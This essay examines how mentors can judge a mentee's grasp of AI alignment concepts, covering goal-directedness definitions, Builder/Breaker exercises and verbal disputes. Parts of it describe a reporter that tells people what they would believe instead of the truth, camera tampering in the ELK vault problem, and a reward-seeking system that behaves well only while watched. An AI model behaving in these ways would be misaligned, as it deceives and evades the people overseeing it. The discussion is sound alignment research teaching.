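A system that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever the environment does, and U never exceeds 1, so π maximises expected utility. Since π could be any policy, every system meets the definition, including the stone and a robot that only twitches. If π chooses at random, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history it might produce, and π is again optimal, though other policies may be too.

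Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2018 post on coherence arguments and noted that the construction was older. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, condenses it to two premises and a conclusion. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

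Shah's version of the construction gave a point for each step at which the system did what the policy prescribed. A reader pointed out that this can fail if the system's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the policy is to walk into a pit at step three, which ends the run with three points. A policy that avoids the pit loses one point, but if it then does what the first policy prescribes, it may collect a hundred more. The first policy is therefore not optimal for the utility function meant to make it optimal. The problem doesn't arise if the run never ends, as Shah had assumed. The version above avoids it by giving 0 to any history that contains a departure from the policy. A mentee who tries the construction on a short-lived system will probably find this problem, which is easy to miss if they have only memorised the result.

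A mentee could also discover the construction without having read Shah, by using "wiggling", a step from Wentworth's workshops. The mentee takes a formal statement and a prototypical example, imagines the example changing in every way the mathematics permits, and checks whether those changes seem right. The mouse example attaches utility to the cheese, but the definition requires only "a utility function", so the mentee can attach utility to the turn itself, and then the mouse can do anything and still count as maximising.

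### Repairing the definition

A mentee's response to the counterexample is more informative than whether they found it. Replying "It has to *really* maximise the function" adds only emphasis. Replying "Then everything has goals" is consistent, but it gives up the difference between the mouse and the marble, which the definition was meant to capture. A less confused mentee notices that the problem comes from choosing the utility function after seeing the behaviour, and asks which functions should count. The main reply in the literature is to restrict the functions, which can be done in several ways.

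The mildest restriction is to ban functions that give every outcome the same utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) excludes these, arguing that a system with such a function has, in effect, no final goals. This is sensible, but it doesn't rule out Shah's construction, because a function that rewards only left turns isn't constant.

Jørgensen and colleagues observe that treating something as an agent with a constant utility function makes no false predictions, but only because it makes no real predictions. They call an agent "non-trivial" only if its policy also changes in response to some change elsewhere in the model. The mouse that always turns left fails this condition. Taken literally, though, the condition still admits a mouse with no preferences whose habits change arbitrarily whenever someone alters the maze, because every habit is optimal under a constant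 utility function. The condition therefore needs to be combined with the ban on such functions.

A stronger restriction limits what the utility function can be about. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) assesses a system against a chosen set of variables, which can leave out the system's own actions. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions. One assigns higher utility to getting the cheese, one assigns higher utility to not getting it, and one is constant. The mouse that always turns left is optimal only under the constant function, so banning constant functions now excludes it.

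MacDermott and colleagues' measure quantifies the behavioural definition that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise. It measures how much better than a coin toss a utility function can predict the mouse's turns, allowing for imperfect skill. For a single left-or-right turn, the score runs from 0 to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69. By the same formula, the mouse that always turns left scores 0 with respect to the cheese but 0.69 with respect to its own turns. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69 with respect to the cheese, which is awkward if "goal-directed towards cheese" is supposed to mean wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could mark such cases.

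Another approach is to penalise complicated utility functions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a definition by Kosoy that weighs each function by its Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes it. Applying the definition exactly would require searching all utility functions. A complexity penalty heavily penalises a function that merely copies a huge table of unrelated moves, but on its own it does little to rule out "turn left", which has a very short program.

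The mentee should now look for counterexamples to the repair they prefer. Suppose they adopt the rule that utility may depend only on outcomes and not on actions. If there is flour on the floor of the maze, turning left leaves prints on the left, and prints are an outcome, so the mouse that turns left and ignores the cheese again counts as pursuing a goal. The rule can also exclude real goals. Someone who wants to win at chess without cheating cares how the final position came about, but an honest game and a dishonest one can end in the same position. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables, and add that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very insightful, because producing that text is its action.

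After this, the mentee might say, "A system is directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it prefers that outcome lets me predict its behaviour better than chance. I have to describe the outcome without mentioning the system's moves. I don't know how to pick the outcome without looking at the behaviour first, and I'm not sure the flour case can be fixed." This is less elegant than the original definition, but it excludes the marble if someone moves the cheese during the test. A second mentor could also see from it where the mentee is still confused.

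The construction is easy to misuse. A mentee who concludes from it that powerful AI systems won't have goals has made a new mistake. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) argues against Shah that being able to rationalise a system's behaviour doesn't make the system coherent, and that coherence arguments do give some reason to expect goal-directedness. Others reply that training which rewards results will seldom produce a system that cares only about following an arbitrary list of moves. This may well be true, and Shah accepts that there are reasons to expect people to build goal-directed systems. But these reasons concern what people will build, and the mentee's definition excludes nothing either way.

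### Students who generate examples

The closest measurements of this marker come from university mathematics. In 1997 Dahlberg and Housman gave 11 undergraduates a few minutes to study the definition of an unfamiliar concept, a "fine" function, which is 0 at every whole number. The function that is 0 everywhere is fine, and so is sin(πx), but x² isn't. Four of the students made up examples without being asked. Dahlberg and Housman reported that students who did this learned considerably more than the others and were best at judging whether conjectures about fine functions were correct. They suggested that teachers might introduce new concepts by requiring students to come up with examples.

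Anne Watson and John Mason developed this idea into advice on designing tasks. They recommend asking for several examples of the same kind, examples that differ only slightly, and examples that have one property but lack another. A student might be asked to find a function that isn't continuous, and then another. These requests resemble a mentor's demand for near misses. Watson and Mason argue that generating examples deepens understanding.

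In *Does Generating Examples Aid Proof Production?*, Iannone, Inglis and colleagues (2010) tested the advice. They recruited 53 mathematics undergraduates at four highly ranked British and American universities and randomly assigned 25 to generate examples of fine functions and 28 to read worked solutions to the same tasks. The tasks followed Watson and Mason's principles. After 20 minutes, both groups tried to prove four statements, including that the sum of two fine functions is fine. The students who had generated examples did slightly worse, by 0.13 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.66 worse to 0.42 better, so the study rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

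Iannone and colleagues also point out that the earlier evidence for the teaching advice was thin. It came from seven students. Four were in the 1997 study and had very mixed success at building a rich understanding of the concept. The other three generated examples unprompted in Housman and Porter's 2003 follow-up with 12 students, and none of them succeeded on the later proof tasks.

The studies conflict over whether making examples helps students learn, but a mentor wants to know whether it is a sign of understanding. Dahlberg and Housman compared students who chose to make examples with students who didn't, so the habit may have reflected ability they already had. Iannone and colleagues told students to make examples and found no gain. Both results could be right if understanding leads students to make examples more than making examples improves their understanding. In that case, the habit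 would be better evidence of understanding when it appears unprompted than after a mentor has drilled it for a term. The follow-up counts against this, because the three students who made examples spontaneously failed at the proofs. With so few students, none of this is settled. Proving things about a ready-made definition is also a different task from working out what "goal" should mean.

### Recalling and constructing

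A second study by Iannone and colleagues looked at how students produce examples. Nine undergraduates learned that a function is "preserved" on a set if it sends every member of the set to a member of the same set. They then thought aloud while trying to find functions that met various conditions. The researchers sorted their attempts using three strategies that Antonini had identified among mathematics research students. In *trial and error*, people recall familiar examples and test them one at a time. In *transformation*, they take an example that nearly works and alter it until it does. In *analysis*, they assume the example exists and work out what else must be true of it until they can recall or build it.

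| Strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 51 | 24 |
| Transformation | 11 | 6 |
| Analysis | 0 | 0 |

Trial and error made up 82% of the attempts, and some students didn't check whether their examples worked. One of them needed a function on all the real numbers that is preserved on the non-zero numbers but not on zero. She wrote 1/x, which has no value at zero, and said that "it feels all right to me". One student succeeded at all eight attempts and another at one of 12. The researchers didn't compare these scores with a separate measure of understanding, so we can't tell whether the more successful student was less confused or just remembered more functions.

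An assessor can also easily skip the check. In a study by Iannone and colleagues, a student had to find a function with a local minimum between −1 and 0 that is preserved on that interval. The student shifted x² sideways to get (x + ½)², and the paper counts this as a success. As printed, the function isn't preserved on the interval, since it sends 0 to ¼. Subtracting ½ would fix it, and perhaps the student did so and the paper left it out. The printed example looks right until someone substitutes a number, and a mentee's clever case about agency may also look right until someone checks it.

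The phrase "on demand" is therefore slightly misleading about what a mentor should want. A mentee who instantly answers "a thermostat" when asked for a borderline agent is almost certainly recalling it. One who goes quiet, starts with the marble and tries tilting the maze may be constructing an example, even if the result is clumsy. A quick answer can be evidence against insight, though slowness is hardly evidence of it, since a lost mentee is slow too.

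Experts build examples more methodically than these students did. *Comprehensive example generation* (2022) reports interviews with 13 mathematicians, who used examples productively when forming conjectures, particularly by listing them systematically and looking for patterns. A mentor can ask for something similar by keeping the case fixed and requesting one change at a time. With the mouse that always turns left, the mentor could ask for the smallest change that would make it goal-directed towards the cheese, and then for a change that would make it only look goal-directed. Stock examples are less useful here because the answer has to fit the specific case.

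The same approach works on someone who already knows Shah's construction. They may be reciting it from the post or from an AI system's answer, so the mentor can ask which utility functions the marble maximises if only its final position counts and the cheese may move. A function that prefers the bottom of the slope, where the cheese used to be, fits the marble perfectly wherever the cheese goes. So the marble isn't directed towards the cheese, but by the repaired definition it may well be directed towards the bottom of the slope. A mentee who sees this has to either accept that the marble has a goal or add another condition, perhaps that the system finds a new route when someone blocks the old one.

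## Anticipating objections

In the last example, the mentor came up with both the marble and moving the cheese. The third marker is that the mentee anticipates such objections, for example by arriving with a definition that already handles the marble, rather than repairing the definition after the mentor raises the case. The objections may also be to plans, predictions or single steps in an argument.

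### Builder/Breaker

Researchers practise anticipating objections with an exercise called Builder/Breaker, in which one side proposes a plan or argument and the other looks for counterexamples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies it to a problem about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system carries out the series whose forecast looks best to people. Some series replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their forecasts look fine too. The predictor must somehow register the tampering, since it forecasts the misleading picture correctly. The problem is to train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from what the predictor has registered.

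A round of the game goes as follows.

1. Builder proposes a training method: train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones.
2. Breaker describes a case in which this might fail. Perhaps the predictor doesn't keep track of "the diamond" at all, but of what occupies each point in space.
3. Builder says what success would look like in that case. The reporter would translate the predictor's information into human terms.
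4. Breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. This one works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that. As long as people are right about every training example, the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores.
5. Builder can argue that Breaker's case is implausible, ask for more details and look for inconsistencies in them.

If Builder wins the argument in step 5, Breaker has to find another case. Here Breaker won, so Builder needed a new proposal. In it, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws, and the operator exploits number 9 while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer would answer incorrectly, so training penalizes it. Breaker responds with a reporter that checks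 all 100 flaws. This reporter does well in training but fails once the AI finds an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

For Breaker to win, Christiano and colleagues also require a case in which the system understands the question and gives a clearly wrong answer that it knows is wrong. Borderline cases don't count. The case can be as improbable as Breaker likes, provided it is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, because the aim is a method that works even in the worst case.

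Abram Demski relaxes this last rule in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). Builder may argue that something is merely probable, but must state the assumptions that make it probable. Suppose Builder says that at least one of several tossed coins will land heads, and Breaker replies that they might all land tails. With ten fair coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, it is negligible. Builder therefore has to say how many coins there are, and Breaker can then ask whether the tosses are independent. Demski asks Breaker both to show that an assumption is implausible and to find cases where every assumption holds but the outcome is still bad. An improbable case can show that an assumption is implausible if it suggests many similar cases that are together too probable to dismiss.

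The same steps work for a definition. A mentee might deal with the marble by proposing that a goal-directed system finds a new route when someone blocks the old one. A river is a counterexample, because it flows round a fallen tree. The mentee had assumed that only something that keeps track of its target can get round an obstacle, and now has to state that assumption. A revised proposal might require routes that lead away from the target at first, as when a mouse backs out of a dead end. A mentee who anticipates objections will point out, before anyone else does, that water behind a dam rises until it spills over, and will try to say whether that counts as such a route.

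### Sweeping objections and small ones

Demski thinks of the game as cooperative, with both players exploring the same set of proposals and each guarding against a different kind of mistake. A helpful Breaker therefore looks for a counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If Breaker can find only a fiddly technical problem, Demski takes this as a good sign, because it suggests that Breaker finds the informal plan plausible and needs more detail to judge it.

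A mentor can follow a mentee's progress over several months by noting how much of each proposal survives objections. Early on, one objection may defeat everything the mentee proposes, as when Shah's construction shows that a definition of goal-directedness excludes nothing. Later objections may resemble the one about the policy of walking into a pit, which required a change to the formula but did not refute the argument. The mentee's objections to other people's work may change in the same way.

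Small objections are a good sign only if someone has looked for large ones. A mentee may question the notation because it is all they understand, and a mentor may do so out of kindness. Demski mentions another exception, a Breaker who vaguely senses that the whole plan is doomed but can only describe technical flaws. He still counts this as slow progress, because the flaws rule out one specific version after another. For a mentor, then, the size of an objection is weak evidence until the mentee has also said what would make the whole idea fail.

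Wentworth's group version is the "game tree of alignment". *MATS Models* describes participants listing strategies for making AI safe, then how each strategy fails, how to patch the failure, how the patch fails, and so on. Where a branch depends on an assumption, they go through the evidence for and against it. The tree soon becomes unmanageable, and they look for bottlenecks that appear on many branches. About 15 people tried this in 2022, using one enormous nested list in a shared document. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that they couldn't manage it.

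Wentworth hopes that the exercise will save newcomers years of work on dead ends. The evidence offered is that Christiano settled on what Wentworth considers a central subproblem within months of adopting Builder/Breaker, after years on other approaches. This is one person's history, and Wentworth was already working on essentially the same subproblem. Several people have at least come up with the format independently. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) describes much the same thing and was written without knowledge of Demski's and Wentworth's earlier descriptions. A shared tree is a poor way to assess anyone, because it soon becomes hard to tell who thought of which objection.

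### Does a system trained on reward want reward?

Demski's main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical score, called reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A mentee who has read a lot about AI safety might claim that such a system will want reward and, given the chance, will take control of its own score instead of doing its task, which is called *wireheading*. Demski easily forgives readers for thinking that researchers confidently predict this. Much of what they have read consists of Breaker's moves, which describe what could go wrong but look like forecasts.

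Suppose a robot mouse gets one point whenever a sensor on the cheese registers a touch. After training, someone installs a switch that also triggers the sensor.

| Situation | A mouse that wants cheese | A mouse that wants reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training, cheese on the left | Goes left, 1 point | Goes left, 1 point |
| Training, cheese on the right | Goes right, 1 point | Goes right, 1 point |
| Later, with the switch closer than the cheese | Passes the switch and goes to the cheese, 1 point | Presses the switch, 1 point |

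The mouse that wants reward and the mouse that wants cheese do equally well in training, so their scores give no reason to expect one over the other. Adding the third situation to the training doesn't help, because pressing the switch also earns a point. If a trainer watches and withholds that point, a mouse that wants reward will learn to leave the switch alone while the trainer is watching.

The mentee should therefore make the weaker claim that reward alone can't rule out a system that wants reward. This isn't a prediction about any particular system, but it is enough to refute a safety plan that relies only on reward. It also counts against the opposite plan, which relies on the system wanting reward. Demski considers that plan about as hopeless, since Breaker only has to ask what happens if the system doesn't wirehead.

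Builder next looks for an alternative to ordinary reward. Demski discusses a proposal by Everitt and colleagues, who start from the fact that a system in ordinary reinforcement learning gets feedback only on the situation it is in. It can therefore never get evidence against the hypothesis that what matters is whatever number the reward circuit produces. Under the proposal, people could also score descriptions of situations that haven't happened, so they could give a low score to one in which the mouse presses the switch. Demski thinks this is significant progress, but the system might still manipulate the people doing the scoring.

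A mentee can learn to replace "will" with "can't rule out" without understanding the argument. The mentor can check by asking what would make one mouse more likely than the other. A mentee who understands the argument knows that the scores can't show this, and considers other evidence, such as which motives the training tends to produce first.

### When every objection seems fatal

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, criticised the exercise in the comments under Demski's post. Turner argued that players keep assuming speculative dangers are real until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". By then they may no longer be addressing the actual problem.

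In Turner's example, a network first learns by prediction and imitation, then receives reward for approaching a diamond but not other objects. Turner conjectures that when the rewards begin, the network knows about training in general but doesn't model its own training in detail. The first rewards would then strengthen motives that involve diamonds, leaving later training little from which to build a desire for reward. Turner accepts that this may be wrong. But players of Builder/Breaker often seem to conclude that basic reinforcement learning obviously won't work, instead of asking which training conditions lead a system to model the feedback process. They then design complicated schemes to avoid a problem that the simple method might not have.

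Demski replies that Builder can answer Breaker with this kind of argument. The game is a search in which players should return to abandoned proposals when the others turn out badly, and if a counterexample rests on a testable assumption, Builder can test it next. Demski suspects that Turner has noticed people's bias towards treating every counterexample as decisive. Turner largely agrees, because he was criticising the process as he remembered experiencing it, not its ideal form.

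Demski and Turner still disagree about how much experiments on present systems can show. Demski admits to a bias against such evidence, because it is hard to generalise with high confidence to much more capable systems. Demski also thinks that a large enough network may already contain parts that model its training, in which case training would have to actively favour motives involving diamonds. Turner answers that one could use this argument against any scoring rule, even a perfect one. For Demski, much depends on whether a network that models its training is more complicated than one that doesn't. Demski would consider a large part of the worry solved if a good measure of simplicity screened out networks that model their training.

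Demski's defence of the rules is convincing, but Turner's criticism applies to how people actually play, which is what a mentor sees. Breaker's part is easier to learn because a single case can win the round. The wiki page *Security Mindset* likewise distinguishes the mindset for finding security holes from the one for building a tight argument that a system is secure. A mentee who raises five objections to every proposal may have learned only how to find holes. The mentor can ask how probable each objection is and what result would make the mentee drop it, then have the mentee defend the proposal.

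In the same exchange, Demski at first admitted to not understanding Turner's criticism at all, wrote out a position step by step, and then guessed that Turner's whole point might be that experiments can settle some of what the game treats as argument. Turner replied that this was most of it and called it a nice summary. Summarising an opponent's view in terms the opponent accepts is a demanding test, and a mentor can set it deliberately. A mentee who thinks that behaviour never reveals goals could write the best case for MacDermott and colleagues' measure, and someone who favours that measure could say whether they would endorse it. This guards against objections that no real opponent would make.

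### Objections that nobody asked for

In Builder/Breaker, somebody has the job of objecting, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks what matters is whether people object when nobody has asked them to. His dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI, 2017) is between Amber, an investor, and Coral, a computer security expert. Amber has put money into drones that will buy and sell goods, and worries that someone could trick them into giving money away. Mr. Topaz, the head of the project, has told her that of course nobody will program the drones to do that. Coral thinks this answer shows that he only imagines the system working as intended. She says people who don't show even ordinary caution "without external prompting" can't do security at all.

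Coral also explains why listening for worried talk doesn't help. Investors who lack the skill will fall for a project leader who looks sober and boasts that the system rejects more than nine thousand common passwords. Many websites require a mixture of capitals, lowercase letters and numbers because their builders copied an impressive-looking rule from somewhere else, which results in passwords like "Password1!".

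Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He wrote that reading the list and agreeing with it can't make someone a core researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch without prompting. The version on MIRI's site, last updated in May 2025, omits this passage but keeps the related complaint that people see it as their job to propose solutions and somebody else's job to prove those solutions wrong.

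A mentor has good reason to give more weight to an objection the mentee raises unprompted. If the mentor asks "Couldn't the mouse just press the switch?" and the mentee explains the problem well a week later, the mentee may have understood it or just remembered it. If the mentee mentions the switch first, the idea at least didn't come from the mentor.

An objection that a mentee raises unprompted could still have come from Yudkowsky's list. A mentee who brings up wireheading at every meeting, for example, may be reciting. The mentor wants to know whether the mentee could have worked out the objection from the proposal in front of them. An objection that applies only to that proposal is better evidence of this than a famous one that applies to any proposal.

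Prompts also differ in how much help they give. A mentee asked "How could this fail?" still has to find an objection, while one asked "What if the mouse presses the switch?" only has to answer it. Yudkowsky's strict standard makes sense for someone who will lead a dangerous project, where there may be nobody to ask even the general question. A mentor mostly wants to know whether a mentee is improving, and someone who needed the specific question in March but only the general one in June has improved. The mentor can wait first, then ask the general question, then the specific one, and note how much prompting the mentee needed.

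A mentor learns less when a mentee raises no objections. The mentee may see none, think them too obvious to mention, or not want to seem difficult. Yudkowsky's dialogue can't show how often each happens, because he decides what Mr. Topaz is capable of.

### What people leave out when arguing their own side

Psychologists have measured something close to this, which they call *myside bias*, the tendency to produce and judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. Perkins, Farady and Bushey were studying it by 1991. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports twelve experiments in which students reasoned about current social and political issues and researchers scored the quality of their arguments. Four of the experiments examined existing critical thinking courses, three examined a short course the researchers designed for high schools, and three tested the effect of prompting students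 to develop their arguments further.

The students neglected the other side of the case more than any other aspect of reasoning. When prompted, they could develop their arguments far more than usual, so Perkins concludes that people don't usually reason near the limits of their ability. This is evidence against assuming that someone who raises no objections unprompted is unable to, at least on everyday topics. The short course had a particularly large effect on attention to the other side.

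That last result is encouraging for teachers, but it also makes a mentee's objections harder to interpret. If a short course can get students to mention the other side much more often, a mentee may start doing so because they have learned that they should, without any change in their concept of a goal. A mentor who has just spent a month on Builder/Breaker should expect the mentee to raise more objections and shouldn't treat the number as a measure of insight.

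More intelligent students were somewhat more biased in these experiments. A mentor therefore can't assume that a bright mentee has considered the other side, though the mentee's skill at arguing may make that mistake more likely. We don't know how much of this carries over to research on agency. Few people have held a view about utility functions since childhood, as they may have about politics, but a mentee who has spent six months on a definition has other reasons to defend it.

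### Answering objections is persuasive

Anticipating objections also makes a speaker more convincing, which gives mentors a reason to be careful. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarises O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of experiments comparing messages that discuss opposing arguments with messages that don't. In 42 studies, messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than messages that ignored them (average correlation 0.08). In 65 studies, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than messages that ignored them (average correlation −0.05).

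These effects are small. If half of all listeners came to agree with the speaker, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54 in 100 did so after hearing a refutation and about 46 in 100 after a message without one. In a larger review, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) covered 1,149 studies of 30 such choices and found small average effects that a speaker can't count on. The studies also measured whether audiences accepted a message, not whether an expert judged the speaker to be less confused. A mentor who knows the subject may be harder to sway, or easier to sway on questions where nobody knows the answer.

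Even so, the two effects could lead mentors to misjudge their mentees. Suppose one mentee claims that the marble has no goal and adds, "Someone might say that marbles have feelings, but they have no nervous system." A second makes the same claim and adds, "By my definition it may be directed towards the bottom of the slope, and I can't see how to avoid that." The first has refuted an objection that nobody would make, while the second has found the most serious problem with the definition and left it open. If mentors respond as the audiences in these experiments did, the first mentee will gain a little credit and the second will lose a little, though the second has shown far more understanding.

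Careful listening should help. O'Keefe reports that the more thought people give to a message, the more its persuasiveness depends on the quality of its arguments. A mentor can write down the best objection they know before the mentee speaks, then see whether the mentee's objections come close to it. The mentor can also ask which objection the mentee can't answer, after making clear that "none" will count against them.

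## Separating subquestions

The fourth marker is that a mentee notices when people are using one word for different questions, and can take the questions one at a time. For example, one mentee says that a financial market is an agent because prices recover after a shock, and another objects that nobody in the market is aiming at the price it settles on. Both are probably right, and they don't contradict each other, because the first is talking about whether prices recover and the second about whether anyone intends the result.

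### Why the words bundle several questions

In people, the properties that make up agency usually occur together. Someone who wants lunch keeps wanting it for a while, has lunch in mind, walks around roadworks on the way to the café, and can be talked into a sandwich instead of soup. The single word "agency" describes people well enough, but it is misleading for systems that have only some of these properties, because it implies that they have the others too.

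A mentee might argue, "The market corrects mispriced shares, so it is trying to price them accurately, so it must have some idea of what they're worth, so it would resist anyone who tried to distort them." Each step would be reasonable about a person, but people have observed only the first claim, that the market corrects mispriced shares. The mentee has switched questions three times, and each switch felt like ordinary inference.

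The word "goal" has the same problem. Whether a mouse has the goal of obtaining cheese is really three questions: what the outcome is, how firmly the mouse sticks to it, and whether the mouse has it in mind. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether someone could satisfy that goal by granting the mouse legal rights to the cheese. Their question is only about the outcome, so watching how hard the mouse tries won't answer it.

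People bundle these questions partly through carelessness, but also because the ideas are hard to work out separately. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes agency as the name for a "whole cluster" of ideas, including intelligence, optimisation and models of the world, which researchers have to work out more or less together. Wentworth compares these researchers to Isaac Newton, who had to get force, mass and acceleration right at the same time and could tell he had because they fitted the law F = ma.

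### Banning the word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a method for finding out whether two people disagree about the world or only about a word. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being behind it at some point. Once the parties separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

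People often can't define their terms as neatly as James did, so the method avoids definitions:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where the disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

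Chalmers gives a rough test for whether the new dispute is "part of" the old one. If reasonable parties came to agree that the new sentence is true, they would also agree that the old one is true, and likewise if they agreed that the new one is false. If the new dispute also depends on what a word means, they ban that word too.

Suppose the two mentees stop using the word "agent". They agree that prices recover after many shocks, and that no trader is aiming at the final price. If they have nothing to add, they never disagreed. But one may add that we can predict the market by treating it as a single trader with fixed tastes, and the other may deny it. Then they disagree about markets, and they can investigate who is right.

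When people dispute what something is, Chalmers recommends giving each proposed definition its own numbered word. The mentees could let *agent₁* mean a system that corrects for disturbance and *agent₂* a system that pictures an outcome and acts to bring it about. They can then ask whether they disagree about either. They might find that one of them predicts that every agent₁ will resist being switched off, though a thermostat is a fairly good counterexample.

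Banning a disputed word doesn't work when no other words can express the dispute. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral dispute. Chalmers thinks this is rare in English and happens only with especially primitive concepts. "Agent" doesn't seem primitive, since people readily explain it in other words. "Wants", in the sense of felt desire, may be closer. When a mentee insists that something remains but can't say what, the mentor can't tell from that alone whether the mentee has reached a primitive concept or lacks the language to explain it, as Soares did with "reasoning about the real world".

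Calling a dispute verbal does not always end it. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) starts from the thought that a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. Chalmers makes an exception for words that carry legal force or strong associations, such as "murder" and "torture". A company that sells its trading program as an "agent" may benefit from such associations, so it can matter who gets to use the word.

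### Is a financial market an agent?

With the word banned, the question about the market divides into at least four others.

*Does its behaviour fit stable preferences?* Traders find it very hard to extract sure profits from a financial market, and on the usual reading of the coherence theorems (which some people dispute), a system that nobody can exploit should behave as though it maximised expected utility. Wentworth looked for the market's utility function and found a result in economics that even an ideal market needn't have one, because the terms on which it will trade depend on how it reached its present holdings.

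Wentworth describes a market whose traders together hold 100 Apple and 100 Google shares and later hold 150 of each, but doesn't work out the prices. A simplified version is easy to calculate. Suppose there are only two traders. Ann always keeps three-quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and Gus does the opposite. Let *w* be Ann's share of their combined wealth. The fraction of all wealth held in Apple is then

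s = ¾w + ¼(1 − w),

and since there are equal numbers of the two shares, one Apple share trades for s / (1 − s) Google shares. If earlier trades left Ann and Gus equally rich, s is ½ and the shares trade one for one. If those trades left Ann with five-sixths of the wealth, s is ⅔ and an Apple share costs two Google shares. The market as a whole holds 150 of each in both cases. No fixed utility function over its total holdings can produce both prices, although Ann and Gus each have perfectly stable preferences. A mentee could rescue the fit by letting utility depend on the market's entire history, but then almost anything would fit, as Shah's construction showed.

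*Does it represent the outcome it produces?* Ann has an opinion about Apple, but neither she nor Gus needs to represent the price they will arrive at. A share price summarises what traders believe, which isn't the same as representing where the price is heading. Futures markets are a harder case, because the June price of wheat for December delivery is something like a forecast of a price that the same traders will help to set. A mentee who answers "no" for markets in general should probably hesitate over futures markets.

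*Does it correct for disturbance?* *The ground of optimization*, an Alignment Forum essay, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of targets, and keeps doing so when something knocks it off course. If a clumsy order pushes a share price up for no good reason, other traders sell and the price usually falls back. According to the essay, every such system can be pushed too far to recover. A panic in which people sell because others are selling may push the market that far.

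*Can it be redirected?* The same essay calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would make it optimise for something else. Changing a few memory registers sends a robot to a different place with its vase, whereas no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different part of its valley. By this standard, a market is mostly not retargetable. A tax on coal will change what the market settles on, but a tax is a large intervention, and the market has no small part where someone could edit the target.

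The market corrects for many disturbances, has no fixed preferences over its holdings, usually doesn't represent its result, and is hard to redirect with a small change. Someone who wants to know whether a market will absorb a shock needs only the answer about correction. The answer about preferences matters for modeling the market as one big investor, and it shows that the model doesn't fit.

### Testing whether a split is real

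A mentee who splits a question into subquestions should check that they are different questions. "Does it have aims?" and "Does it have objectives?" ask the same thing in different words. If the subquestions are separate, their answers can vary independently, so the mentee should try to find a case for every combination of answers. Leaving out preferences for the moment, there are eight combinations.

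| Does it represent its result? | Does it correct for disturbance? | Would a small change give a different result? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A robot moving a vase to a place stored in its memory |
| Yes | Yes | No | The same robot with the place stored on a thousand chips, which outvote any chip that someone alters |
| Yes | No | Yes | A printer, which holds an image of the page but prints on regardless if the paper slips |
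| Yes | No | No | An engraved printing plate |
| No | Yes | Yes | A bacterium swimming towards sugar |
| No | Yes | No | A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley |
| No | No | Yes | Moving billiard balls, which all stop elsewhere if someone shifts one of them |
| No | No | No | A brick on a flat floor |

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth explains that *E. coli* carries a sensor molecule whose chemical state follows the recent trend in sugar. While sugar is increasing, the cell keeps swimming. When sugar decreases, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. The cell tracks whether conditions have been improving, not where it will end up, though biologists like to say that it models its world. Changing the sensor could presumably make it follow another chemical.

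Filling in the table also exposes a fault in the questions, and finding it is more useful than the finished table. The essay defines retargetability only for systems that are still optimising after the change, so the printer and the billiard balls can't qualify, and two rows become impossible. The table avoids this by counting any system where a small change gives a different result, but then the billiard balls qualify, and nobody would call them redirectable. The mentee has to choose between a question that partly repeats the one about correction and a question that is too loose.

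Adding stable preferences doubles the number of rows. The hardest new row to fill is the one for a system that corrects for disturbance but has no stable preferences, because whatever a system keeps returning to looks like what it prefers. The market fits this row because its prices recover from a clumsy order but return to a level that shifts with the wealth of Ann and Gus.

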